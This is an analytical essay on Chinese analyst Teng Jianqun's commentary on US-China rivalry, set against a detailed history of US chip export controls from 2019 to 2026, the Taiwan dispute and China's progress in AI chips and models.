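# Teng Jianqun on US-China AI competition, export controls and technology rivalry

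## Who is Teng Jianqun, and what dispute is he commenting on?

Teng Jianqun (滕建群) is a Chinese analyst of arms control and American foreign policy. A retired colonel of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), he joined the China Institute of International Studies (CIIS), the think tank of China's foreign ministry, in 2004 and later ran its department for American studies. He comments on US-China relations in Chinese and international outlets. Much of the friction between the two countries now concerns advanced computer chips. Since 2019 the United States has increasingly restricted Chinese companies' access to chip technology, and since 2022 it has done so largely to slow their work on artificial intelligence.

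### From the navy to American studies

The fullest account of his career comes from the Asan Institute (2012), a think tank in Seoul. Teng served in the PLA Navy from 1979 to 1992 and then at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's research institution, where he edited the journal *World Military Review*. He left the armed forces in September 2004, after 25 years, and went straight to CIIS. He earned a first degree in English literature at a naval college in 1983, a master's in military science at the Academy in 1995, a second master's in South Asian studies in London in 1999, and a doctorate in international relations at Peking University in 2006.

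He first worked on nuclear weapons there, as director of the institute's arms-control centre. In the first half of 2010 he was a visiting scholar at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). CISAC's *Teng Jianqun* lists his topic as the initiative for a nuclear-free world and its bearing on China-US relations. He still held the arms-control post in November 2012, when the Asan profile appeared. The Carnegie Endowment's undated profile, *Jianqun Teng*, lists him as director of American studies. A speaker bureau's page, *滕建群*, dates the move to 2013, which is consistent with both profiles.

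The bureau's page also lists his publications, including yearly reports on arms control and disarmament, surveys of the world's nuclear forces, and a 2011 book on American non-proliferation policy. The book is the closest of these to the subject of chip controls, since non-proliferation also works largely by denying other states a technology. None of the listed works concerns semiconductors or AI, but the latest dated title is from 2012, before the dispute began. The page should be read with some caution because users upload the bureau's profiles, and this one credits Teng with more than 200 newspaper commentaries in one paragraph and more than 50 in another. Still, all the profiles show that his training equips him to judge what American governments want and how armed forces respond to one another, but gives him no special expertise on questions such as how soon a Chinese factory could match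 a Taiwanese one.

### How to read his comments

Teng has written for both foreign and Chinese readers. China-US Focus' *Teng Jianqun* lists two articles, from 2016 and 2017, on Donald Trump's first election and transition, and he wrote a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *China's Nuclear Deterrence in the Asian and Global Contexts*. In China, the speaker bureau bills him as a special commentator for the state broadcaster CCTV and mentions pieces in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and the army's *PLA Daily*. He also gives interviews in Chinese, including one about Taiwan in June 2022 to the outlet Capital News, which still described him as a CIIS researcher. English readers know that interview through excerpts published by MEMRI, an American organisation that translates foreign media, whose editors chose the passages and the headline.

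CIIS is close to the ministry it belongs to, and people move between the two. The World Economic Forum profile of Su Ge, a president of the institute, lists postings as minister counsellor in Washington and as ambassador to Suriname and Iceland. A department head there probably hears how diplomats are discussing a question, and probably has little room to contradict settled policy in public. But Teng is not a spokesman, and his forecasts of American moves and guesses about their motives don't commit anyone in the Chinese government. When his remarks match the official line, it isn't possible to tell why from his affiliation. He may be repeating the line, he may have helped shape it, or an editor may have called him because he could be relied on to agree.

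An article on chip controls from the state newspaper *Global Times* combines news reporting, expert opinion and a government statement. China's trade-promotion council, CCPIT, republished it as *Washington moves to block Chinese firms located outside China* (2026). The facts about the American measure come from Reuters. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade-policy academy, objected that the measure had no solid legal or economic basis, and Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, would lose ground to Chinese suppliers. The government appears only in the last paragraph, which cites an earlier statement by Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, opposing the use of trade and technology as weapons. Only the experts make predictions, and comments by Teng in such an article would have the same status as theirs.

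Commentary of this kind leans one way, though it is less uniform than outsiders sometimes assume. Another *Global Times* article, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), reported Chinese analysts as conceding that tighter controls could partly constrain China's access to computing power. *China Daily*, the main English-language state newspaper, adds a disclaimer to outside contributions. For example, a note on a page of commentary by Siddharth Chatterjee and Fred Teng separates Chatterjee's views from the newspaper's own. Fred Teng, who praises the May 2026 Trump-Xi summit on that page, is not Teng Jianqun.

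### Why chips matter for AI

A large AI model has billions of numerical settings. Training adjusts these settings repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well, and each round takes an enormous number of multiplications. Specialised chips do many of these at once, and developers link thousands of chips for a single training run. Using the trained model also takes chips. Its speed then depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch the settings from memory, which is why the American rules limit memory as well as calculation. A developer with weaker chips can buy more of them or write more efficient software, but uses more electricity, money and time.

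In *美国政府 2022 年至 2024 年的芯片出口管制*, a Chinese translation of a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Harithas and Schumacher traced the logic of US chip export controls to two facts: frontier AI needs ever more computing power, and the supply chain for the most advanced processors and memory is in the United States and a few allied countries. Whoever controls one indispensable step, such as the design software or a particular machine, can hold up every step after it.

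How much the AI competition depends on chips is debatable. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that the chip race will determine which country leads in AI. However, chips are one of several inputs. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, says that China leads in developing talent and in energy infrastructure, while the United States has about 23 times as much private investment.

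### The terms of the dispute

Export controls are government rules that forbid selling certain goods or technology abroad, or require a licence to do so. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the controls relevant here. Some apply to particular buyers, such as the foreign organisations on the Entity List, to which American exports need a licence. Others apply to particular products, such as chips above a given performance level. The foreign direct product rule extends controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, which lets Washington stop a Taiwanese manufacturer from supplying a Chinese customer.

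Exporters can sometimes still sell goods that require a licence. BIS refuses applications by default under a "presumption of denial", but considers each one individually under "case-by-case review". Moving a chip from the first category to the second can reopen a market without changing the list of controlled goods.

The political vocabulary is more contested. The US government has called its rivalry with China "strategic competition" since 2017. Many Chinese analysts treat the term as another name for containment, a policy of limiting another state's power by restricting its economy, technology, alliances or military reach. In *地缘技术视角下的美国对华芯片遏压*, Zhao (2023), who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, uses a word that combines containment and suppression, and describes American efforts to build "chip alliances". This is Zhao's argument, not Teng's. A more neutral name for such alliances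 is technology coalitions, which are groups of states that coordinate controls, supply chains, standards or research in advanced technology.

American officials preferred the phrase "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies with military importance. In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, Triolo argues that the controls have since expanded to cover large parts of the semiconductor and advanced computing industries. The record supports this, though the controls have not tightened at every step.

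### The controls from 2019 to 2026

*Chips, China and Choke Points* (Steinfeld, 2025) begins the history of the present controls in 2016, but the case of Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, made them famous. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. A year later, Washington made the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and others stop supplying Huawei and added more than 100 Chinese companies to the list, according to *美国加大芯片制裁之时,中国半导体出口破万亿*, an account from the Chinese state-media outlet Huanqiu. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* recounts how the combined loss of chips, design software and chipmaking equipment effectively shut Huawei out of 5G phones until it launched the Mate60 Pro in August 2023.

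In October 2022 the Biden administration moved from penalizing individual companies to restricting exports of advanced chips to any buyer in China, along with the means of making them. Officials then repeatedly revised the rules. On 2 December 2024 they extended trade restrictions to 136 Chinese entities and four overseas subsidiaries, most of them connected with chipmaking equipment. Foreign media had expected about 200 companies, and Huanqiu's account presents the shorter list as a retreat.

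The widest version, the AI Diffusion Rule, came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip licences and controlled the settings, known as weights, of some AI models. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, shows that BIS did not formally rescind most of the rule until 19 November 2026, and that exporters spent the eighteen months in between unsure which parts still applied. Some accounts date the withdrawal too early, to May 2025.

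In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls on China itself. It began reviewing export applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, a strong processor one generation behind the best. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) gives the limits as a "total processing performance" (a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Buyers also had to accept third-party testing and a ban on military use, and the US government would take a share of the revenue.

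Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments agreed to hold official talks on AI. Their only previous round, in Geneva in May 2024, had led to nothing. During the visit, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. No chips had arrived when Fudan University published its analysis ten days later. Trump said China had chosen not to buy them because it wanted to develop its own. The Fudan analysis attributed the delay to the American terms, though both explanations could be true. It mainly cited the revenue share and a requirement to route the chips through the United States for testing, which fed Chinese fears of tampering.

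Two weeks after the summit, the controls tightened again. BIS guidance of 31 May, which the press reported in early June, confirmed that the most advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, need a licence when the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, wherever the subsidiary is located. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Trump officials disputed that there had ever been a gap. One industry source, speaking to Reuters, estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone out in the meantime. Even a fraction of that number would provide a large amount of computing power. The guidance did not require data centres to switch off chips they already had.

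Meanwhile, diplomacy continued. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that by mid-September nothing had been signed and no licensed chips had been delivered. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that the two leaders agreed later that month to set up a channel for AI safety.

China also controls exports of AI technology, and its controls are older than most of the American rules on AI chips. In August 2020 it added AI techniques such as personalised recommendation to its catalogue of technologies that need an export licence.

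The latest American rule covers chips that never enter China. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and train its model over the internet. Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, reported that the administration issued the rule on 16 November, days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. That executive had led a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million points of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Fewer than 600 chips at January's ceiling of 21,000 points each would reach that threshold, which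 is a small cluster by the standards of frontier AI.

Morrison Foerster also note a new licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips stays in force worldwide. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. At the end of November, Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said Washington would tighten the controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

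## How has he explained American intentions under Trump and Biden?

Most of Teng's dated commentary on American intentions comes from two articles he wrote around Trump's first inauguration and several interviews he gave in 2022, Biden's second year in office. In the articles, he attributed American policy mainly to domestic problems. In the interviews, he described a deliberate effort to hold China back. This difference doesn't necessarily mean he changed his mind, because he had already given part of the later explanation in 2017, and circumstances had also changed considerably by 2022.

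### November 2016: a weakened country turns inward

Nine days after the 2016 election, Teng (2016), in *Neutrality*, traced "America First" to an old American habit of staying out of other countries' wars. The young republic declared itself neutral in Europe's conflicts so that it could trade and grow stronger. Woodrow Wilson did the same in 1914, and by Teng's figures American exports to Britain and France grew from $754 million that year to $2.75 billion in 1916. Teng concluded that neutrality was an expedient that a weak country used to gain time.

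He then argued that the United States was weak again. He traced the decline to the decade of war against terrorism, and said the financial crisis had made it worse and the two parties were too hostile to each other to repair the damage. The government shutdown of 2013 forced Barack Obama to cancel visits to four Southeast Asian countries, and Obama backed away from his threat to strike Syria over chemical weapons. Teng reasoned that a president who inherited these problems would put the domestic economy first, pull back from regional disputes, including those in the Asia-Pacific, and soften his line towards other major powers. He would also make trade harder for China through tariffs, lawsuits and currency policy. China-US Focus, which published the article, introduced it by asking whether Trump's approach would lead to isolation or trade wars, and Teng expected some of both.

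The history he cites doesn't support his argument very well. By his own figures, US exports to Germany fell from $245 million to $29 million over the same two years, so by 1916 the neutral United States was supplying one side almost exclusively. The article correctly predicted tariffs, but the softer diplomatic line towards China that it also predicted did not last. At the end of 2017 the administration named China a strategic competitor in its National Security Strategy.

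### February 2017: rivalry as an undercurrent

Teng had revised the diplomatic half of his forecast well before then. In *China-US Relations Brace for a Period of Adaptation* (2017), published less than three weeks after Trump's inauguration, he predicted that the new administration would see China as its primary rival.

He still explained Trump's victory by domestic causes: the 2008 crisis, the feud between the parties and public anger at the establishment. But he added that Wall Street and "military complex groups" were now openly exerting the influence they had used behind the scenes for decades, and that Trump was building his presidency on both. He attributed the rivalry with China to the growth of its economy and armed forces, its creation of new development banks, and American fears that it would rise at their expense. Teng also claimed that the United States had planned to concentrate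 on China since the Cold War, but had repeatedly postponed the plan because of the attacks of September 2001, the wars that followed, the Arab Spring and the crisis in Ukraine. He therefore called the change in American policy an "undercurrent" that owed little to Trump personally.

That claim is hard to test because any period of good relations can be explained as a time when distractions kept the plan dormant. Teng also cited no document or official to show that the plan existed.

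Teng nevertheless expected the two governments to manage their friction. He thought Trump was less ideological than other politicians and would run the country like a large company, bargaining hard and then settling. Trump's preference for bilateral talks might even speed up negotiations on an investment treaty. Teng also saw the two economies as complementary, with China at the middle and lower end of the value chain and the United States at the upper end. This last reason could hold only while China stayed in that position. According to *从特朗普 1.0 到特朗普 2.0* (Zhu Feng and Ling Banghao, 2025), the American tariffs of 2018 focused on goods connected with Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan for moving into advanced manufacturing.

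Teng's optimism was common at the time. In *Chinese Views on the Trump Administration's Asia Policy*, Swaine surveyed official and expert statements from the election to the Trump-Xi summit of April 2017 and found most of them restrained or hopeful. He gave three likely reasons: Chinese observers had learned that American candidates talk tough and then moderate, they saw Trump as a pragmatic dealmaker, and Beijing wanted no foreign crisis before the Communist Party's congress that autumn. The last reason makes Teng's optimism harder to interpret, because an analyst at the foreign ministry's think tank might have written calmly in those months whatever he privately expected.

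Other Chinese specialists on the United States also thought the relationship was still open to influence. In *特朗普执政与中美关系走向*, published in the same month as Teng's second article, Wu Xinbo (2017) saw new challenges and opportunities but expected relations to develop from their existing base. Later that year, in *特朗普政府“美国优先”外交政策*, Da Wei (2017) described Trump's China policy as transactional and said its future depended mainly on contests inside the administration. Da Wei gave the outcome of those contests more weight than Teng did, since Teng thought a long-standing undercurrent would push policy the same way whoever won.

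### From the trade war to Biden

Little of Teng's commentary from 2018 to 2021 is easy to find, although Chinese writing on trade friction with the United States multiplied. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) noted that the main Chinese academic database held more than 3,000 pieces on the subject published since 1982, 1,800 of them from nine months of 2018. The one accessible item by Teng is an interview with CGTN (2019), the international channel of China's state television, from the day Trump and Xi agreed to restart trade talks. In its summary, CGTN says only that he discussed whether the restart was a hopeful sign for settling the dispute, and gives neither his answer nor his explanation of the breakdown.

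In May 2022 Teng responded to a speech on the Biden administration's China policy by Antony Blinken, the secretary of state. In *The (Biden) Administration's Approach to the People's Republic of China* (2022), Blinken said Washington would "shape the strategic environment around Beijing" to advance an open and inclusive international system. In a two-minute interview, CGTN's *Expert: China to follow development tendency of world not the U.S.* (2022), Teng called the American messages contradictory because Washington wanted an inclusive system but also wanted countries to align with it. His point about the speech is reasonable, though a government can keep a trading system open to everyone and still have closer partners within it. In October he responded to Biden's National Security Strategy. CGTN's *Expert: U.S.' view of China as a rival* (2022) gives his view in one sentence, that treating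 China as a rival is out of step with where the world is heading.

### The Taiwan interview of June 2022

Teng said much more to Capital News about the "Monterey Talks", regular defence talks between the United States and Taiwan. MEMRI's footnote gives a *Beijing Daily* web address for the interview and the date 24 June 2022. The Chinese original is hard to find, but MEMRI's selection is long and includes the interviewer's questions.

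Teng's first charge was that Biden and Blinken "are saying one thing, but doing another". He said they repeatedly promised to respect the one-China principle while American ships and aircraft went through the Taiwan Strait almost every month and Congress passed laws to encourage official visits. He also said that arms sales to Taiwan had grown and that Washington had relaxed its limits on the quality of the weapons, so Taiwan was getting weapons suited to attack as well as defence.

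Teng was partly right, but he went too far in saying that the Americans had violated all their commitments. Jie Dalei (2023), in *美国对台政策的模糊与清晰*, found that US practice on Taiwan had shifted further than declared policy under both Trump and Biden. Teng's evidence about weapons is also relevant to a 1982 communiqué, in which the United States said it intended to reduce its arms sales gradually. But the United States never accepted Beijing's one-China principle. Its own one-China policy acknowledges China's claim to Taiwan without endorsing it, and it has always tied the reduction in arms sales to a peaceful approach by Beijing.

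He next claimed that Washington uses Taiwan to contain China. Biden had said in Japan that the United States would defend Taiwan militarily. Teng denied that this was a slip of the tongue and took it as a signal to Tokyo and Taipei, meant to obstruct reunification and preserve American dominance in the Asia-Pacific. He also suggested that American media and think tanks were talking up the danger of an invasion to provoke one and leave China bogged down. The phrase about using Taiwan to contain China isn't Teng's own, and *大国竞争与美国干涉台湾问题的新趋向* (Zhao Minghao and Yang Hongjia, 2024) uses it as a standard term.

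Some of the evidence he gave for this motive is weak. Taiwan planned to buy 108 Abrams tanks, which Teng considered too heavy for its bridges and rice fields, and he inferred that they were really American equipment stored for use in regional conflicts. That would mean shipping tanks off an island during a war, when Washington could store them somewhere safer. A simpler explanation is that Taiwan's army wanted tanks, and Teng himself said that Taipei initiates requests for weapons. Jie instead attributes the American changes mainly to a belief that Beijing is increasingly able and willing to use force, and to a shift in American strategic thinking about the island. If Jie is right, Biden's remark was an attempt at deterrence.

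Teng's third claim is that the Indo-Pacific Strategy, Washington's plan for the region, gives the Defense Department, Congress, arms companies and research bodies a pretext to "grab the wallets of the taxpayers". In the excerpts he gives no budget figures and names no company. The incentive is real, but it would favour spending against any plausible enemy, so it can't explain why Washington settled on China or why policy hardened when it did. Zhu and Ling make a more modest argument, that groups that benefit from bad relations lobby to keep them bad. They also describe a business interest on the other side, since Nvidia twice designed chips for the Chinese market that fell outside the latest American controls.

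### How much did his explanation change?

Teng's explanation of American intentions has changed less than his tone suggests. In 2017 he was already writing about a long-standing American design against China and a military lobby behind the president. He has since lost his confidence that bargaining would contain the friction.

American policy and Chinese opinion of it had both changed in the meantime. Wuthnow's *Just Another Paper Tiger* found that Chinese analysts were already describing Trump's Indo-Pacific strategy as containment before Biden took office. *Views from the Peoples Republic of China on US China Relations*, by the American research organisation CNA, records a brief recovery of hope in early 2021, when one veteran scholar spoke of a "window of hope", and then a growing view that Biden's approach did not differ fundamentally from Trump's. Wuthnow and Ji compared 31 articles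 by leading Chinese strategists from the Trump years with 16 from after Biden took office, and report that the writers had come to see a "full-scope containment plot". Teng's 2022 remarks fit that trend, but without more of his work from the years between, it is impossible to tell whether he came to this view before or after other Chinese analysts.

His subject had changed too. Neither of his articles for China-US Focus mentions Taiwan, although Trump had taken a call from its president two months before the second appeared. Chinese officials and media used harsher language about Taiwan even in the hopeful months that Swaine surveyed. China's foreign minister warned that anyone who undermined the one-China principle would drop a rock on their own feet, and *Global Times* urged Beijing to make military force a real option. Teng would probably have sounded much the same in early 2017 as he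 did in 2022 if someone had interviewed him then about arms sales to Taiwan.

The audiences also differed. The articles were in English, on a site about US-China relations, while Capital News interviewed him in Chinese and asked leading questions about American "petty acts" and "salami-slicing". His comments to CGTN's foreign viewers in the same year were milder, at least in the channel's short summaries. The Carnegie Endowment cautions more generally that the party-state controls the media and, to a lesser extent, expert opinion, although views vary and the official line can change.

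In 2017 Teng attributed American anxiety partly to China's growing strength, including its new fighters, ships and missiles, but in the 2022 excerpts he attributes American policy only to American causes. This difference is harder to explain by the setting.

### Continuity from Trump to Biden and back

Zhu and Ling, both at Nanjing University, explain more fully why American policy stayed on course, and divide that policy into four phases. It took shape between Trump's inauguration and April 2018, and over the next six months the government put it into practice through tariffs and measures against Chinese technology companies. It then spread into other fields, such as Taiwan and 5G networks, until Trump left office, and Biden intensified it. The aims stayed the same while the methods changed. *Compete without breaking ties*, their English version for *China Daily* (Zhu and Ling, 2025), contrasts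 Trump's pursuit of broad "decoupling" through maximum pressure with Biden's "selective decoupling", which relied on allies and concentrated on key technologies such as AI.

They attribute the continuity to institutions. Both parties came to regard China as a strategic competitor, and Congress, the State Department and the CIA set up special bodies to deal with it, so any new government now starts by assuming rivalry. Unlike Teng's claim of a dormant plan, this explanation can be checked against the dates of laws, offices and budgets. Wu Xinbo (2021), in *拜登执政与中美战略竞争走向*, had reached a similar view early in Biden's term, and Ni Feng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told the South China Morning Post after Biden's first 100 days that he saw more continuity than expected.

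Zhu and Ling forecast that tariffs, export restrictions and sanctions would be broader and harsher in Trump's second term than before. They also noted that the administration was split into factions and that Trump saw China as a partner as well as a competitor. The relaxed chip rules of January 2026 fit that observation better than the forecast. The rules also seem to resemble the behaviour Teng predicted in 2017, that of a president who runs the country as a company and will reopen a market for a share of the revenue. Teng himself seems not to have commented. The latest dated item by him that is easy to find, CGTN's *Expert: China is one of the most important mediators in global affairs* (2024), is about Chinese diplomacy and lists him as director of a diplomacy centre at Hunan Normal University.

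### The American reply

American officials and many American analysts would reject the premise that Washington acted first. In a 2020 report to Congress, *A Global Contest for Power and Influence*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argues that Beijing has long wanted to match American power and now aims to surpass it, and that Chinese leaders grew more aggressive after the 2008 financial crisis and Xi's rise in 2012. On Taiwan, Glaser's *The role of diplomacy in US management of cross-Strait relations* (2026) points to large Chinese exercises and other military, economic and diplomatic pressure. In her view, America's role is to prevent Beijing from imposing its will by force or coercion, not to decide the island's future.

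The commission's argument has the same weakness as Teng's undercurrent, because both attribute many years of varied conduct to a single lasting ambition. Glaser's argument is easier to check against events. It also accounts for the fact, which Teng left out in 2022, that Chinese military pressure gives Taiwan its own reasons to buy weapons.

Americans also reply that their measures are limited. Zhu and Ling report that the Biden administration repeatedly denied seeking a new Cold War or trying to encircle China, and that it considered full economic decoupling neither possible nor desirable. Like Teng, they discount these denials because of what the administration did. The disagreement is partly about what "containment" means. Even narrow chip controls qualify if the word covers any attempt to limit another state's power, but if it means trying to stop China's growth altogether, the large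 trade that Washington left alone is evidence against it. Neither definition establishes the motive, because a government could have restricted the same chips and sold the same missiles whether it feared an attack on Taiwan or wanted to stay dominant in Asia.

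## What has he said about chips, AI and technology coalitions, and do the arguments hold up?

It is hard to find any comment by Teng, in Chinese or English, on chip controls, Huawei, competition in AI, the Quad or AUKUS, though he may have made some on television that nobody transcribed. His dated remarks closest to these topics are about military hardware. In January 2022 he said on CCTV-7, state television's defence channel, that Chinese air patrols near Taiwan let the air force learn the area's weather, waters and airspace, according to the transcript in MEMRI's *Chinese International Affairs Expert* (2022). He said this knowledge would help in any large-scale operation later.

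In the Capital News interview that June, which MEMRI also translated, he did discuss a partner's use of American technology. He said that Taiwan's data links and command system were basically the same as the American military's, and that a type of radar used to watch for Soviet missiles in the Cold War was now used to monitor the mainland from north-western Taiwan. These remarks don't indicate what he thinks about selling Nvidia chips to Chinese companies.

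Teng is not on record as making any of the three arguments about chip controls that other people repeatedly make in the outlets where he appears: that Washington uses security as an excuse for holding China back, that the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance, and that coalitions against China harm their own members. He has, however, accused Washington of using Taiwan to contain China.

### Is security a pretext?

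China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, has made the official version of this charge. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department added Chinese organisations in semiconductors, biotechnology, aerospace and logistics to the Entity List, and MOFCOM accused the department of overstretching the concept of national security. A CGTN opinion piece (2025) argued that the United States was used to technological dominance and had been unsettled by Huawei's Ascend AI chips and China's progress in 5G. In Cheng's *Countermeasures to safeguard China interests* (2024), a *China Daily* interview, the Beijing trade scholar Tu Xinquan likewise said that the United States had long hoped to curb China's technological rise.

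This interpretation predates the controls on AI chips. In *Seizing Core Technologies*, Segal (2019) found that Chinese analysts already saw American limits on investment, telecoms companies and exports as part of a strategy to slow China's rise in science and technology. Those analysts can't have based their conclusion on the October 2022 rules, though they may have correctly foreseen them.

Some American statements support them. Three weeks before those rules came out, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies, and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, describes the US government as looking to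 "choke off" China's advanced chip sector.

The American guidance of May 2025 on Huawei's Ascend chips is also hard to explain by security alone. It warned companies that using the chips could violate US export controls, reasoning that Huawei had probably obtained them with American technology and without a licence. MOFCOM replied that Washington was trying to ban Chinese AI chips worldwide, Huanqiu reported. Firms in third countries that use Ascend chips give Huawei revenue and customers, but they don't give the Chinese army computing power. Washington might fear what Huawei would later build with the money, but that reasoning would justify restricting almost any successful Chinese technology company.

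Still, the aims of holding China back and protecting American security overlap. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that leaders in both countries regard chips and AI as critical to both economic competitiveness and national security. The processor that trains a chatbot can also help a navy identify ships in satellite images, and a seller can't remove the military use while keeping the civilian one. A government that worries about the military use therefore has to slow the civilian industry too. CSIS doubts that controls are enough by themselves but accepts that denying China the most advanced chips makes sense for national security.

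The Chinese argument is right about what the controls are meant to do, but it doesn't follow that security is a pretext. The argument gets stronger as the controls spread to products with less military value, which Triolo also complains about. The terms of January 2026 don't fully fit either side's account. A government set on keeping China as far behind as possible would not have offered it the H200, and taking a share of Nvidia's revenue does not make a dangerous chip safer.

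### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Chinese experts have made this argument for years. Huang Renwei of Fudan University said at a *Global Times* conference that Washington overrated its "small yard, high fence" policy and that China had already broken the blockade in some areas (*China has broken the US blockade in certain technological areas*, Global Times, 2023). In March 2025, Li Daokui, an economist at Tsinghua University, told Global Times that American curbs could push China's technology sector forward. Tu goes further than either, claiming that the measures become less effective each time Washington escalates.

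Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, agreed with much of this. At a trade show in Taipei in May 2025, he said the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, according to China Daily. He put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 50 percent, down from 95 percent at the start of Biden's term. Huang was well placed to know Nvidia's sales, but his opinion of the policy should be discounted somewhat because he wanted permission to sell more chips in China.

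The mechanism is plausible. With a free choice, a Chinese company would usually have bought the American chip, because it was faster and came with software that programmers already knew. Chinese suppliers therefore had few demanding customers and little chance to improve. Once Washington banned the better product, buyers had to use the local one, report its faults and pay for the next version. The same applies to chipmaking machines.

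But China's drive for self-reliance began before the controls. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2014 Chinese policy that set the goal of a world-leading chip industry by 2030. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* places the turning point in Chinese strategic thinking between 2018 and 2022, before the broad controls of October 2022 but during the American measures against Huawei. By 2019, according to Segal, Beijing was already putting more effort into "core technologies", protecting its supply chains and looking for other foreign sources. The controls probably accelerated this work, especially among private companies that had seen no reason to join in. Nobody can say by how much, because that would require knowing what China would have done if it had kept its access to American chips.

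Market share is a poor measure of progress. *China Daily* cited a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that domestic suppliers would take nearly 40 percent of the Chinese market in 2025, almost the same share as foreign suppliers. A local supplier's share rises when a government bars its main competitor, even if its product is no better than before.

The figures are more useful for estimating what the controls cost American companies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that US firms had lost over $33 billion in sales to Huawei from 2021 to 2024, or about $8 billion a year. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that such losses leave American firms with less revenue to invest in the next generation of technology. This has not happened to Nvidia so far. Its revenue more than doubled to about $130 billion in the year to January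 2025, because demand elsewhere far outweighed its losses in China. The danger is greater for companies that make chipmaking tools or ordinary components, which have had no comparable boom.

#### How far behind are Chinese chips?

Huawei's Mate60 Pro phone, released in August 2023, is the most famous evidence that the controls failed. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, made the phone's processor on a "7-nanometre" process, the name for a manufacturing generation. SMIC had no access to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, so it used older equipment to expose layers several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. TSMC reached the same generation in 2018, and by 2023 it was making phone processors two full generations ahead.

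Writing about the Mate60 Pro, CSIS distinguishes between controls that fall short of their aims and controls that are useless. This is a useful distinction because commentators on both sides tend to ignore it. The phone showed that American officials had not stopped China from making advanced chips, but not that Chinese factories could make them as well, as cheaply or in as large numbers as they would have with free access to foreign machines.

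The gap in AI chips was still large two years later. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told a House subcommittee that the best American AI chips were about five times better than China's best. He had worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, so he was partly judging his own work. If his figure is right, a Chinese developer needs roughly five domestic chips to match one American chip. China has the electricity to run them, but making enough is harder because each chip takes up scarce capacity in China's most advanced factories.

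Beijing's plans suggest it sees the gap too. Duchâtel, of the French think tank Institut Montaigne, lists the targets for 2026 to 2030, which include chip sales of more than 2.4 trillion yuan (about €288 billion), an annual output of 600 billion chips, and breakthroughs at 7–10 and 3–5 nanometres. TSMC began mass production at 3 nanometres at the end of 2022. Duchâtel nonetheless calls the effort a "relentless steamroller". The volume targets may matter more than the targets for the smallest sizes, because cars, appliances and many weapons use older chips.

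American controls on chipmaking tools have also had more gaps than either side's rhetoric implies. The December 2024 rules covered 24 kinds of equipment, three kinds of software and the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI processors, according to USAGM's *US to block sale of cutting-edge, chip-making equipment to China* (2024). Welch and Schneider suggested in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (2024) that Chinese companies had stockpiled so much beforehand that parts of the rules were already obsolete. As late as April 2026, FDD reported, the Commerce Department was still sending letters to American toolmakers to stop sales to particular plants of the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong. China's progress so far therefore shows how well partial controls work when China has plenty of warning. Supporters of tighter rules take this as a reason to close the gaps. The Hinrich Foundation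 (2025) is more doubtful and argues that lists of products and companies are too blunt to stop only the transfers that matter.

#### What do Chinese AI models show?

China has done better in AI models than in chips. The best models that anyone can download and run are now Chinese, though they trail the strongest American systems by some months. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, describes near-panic in Washington and says the second Trump administration has reportedly considered banning Chinese models outright.

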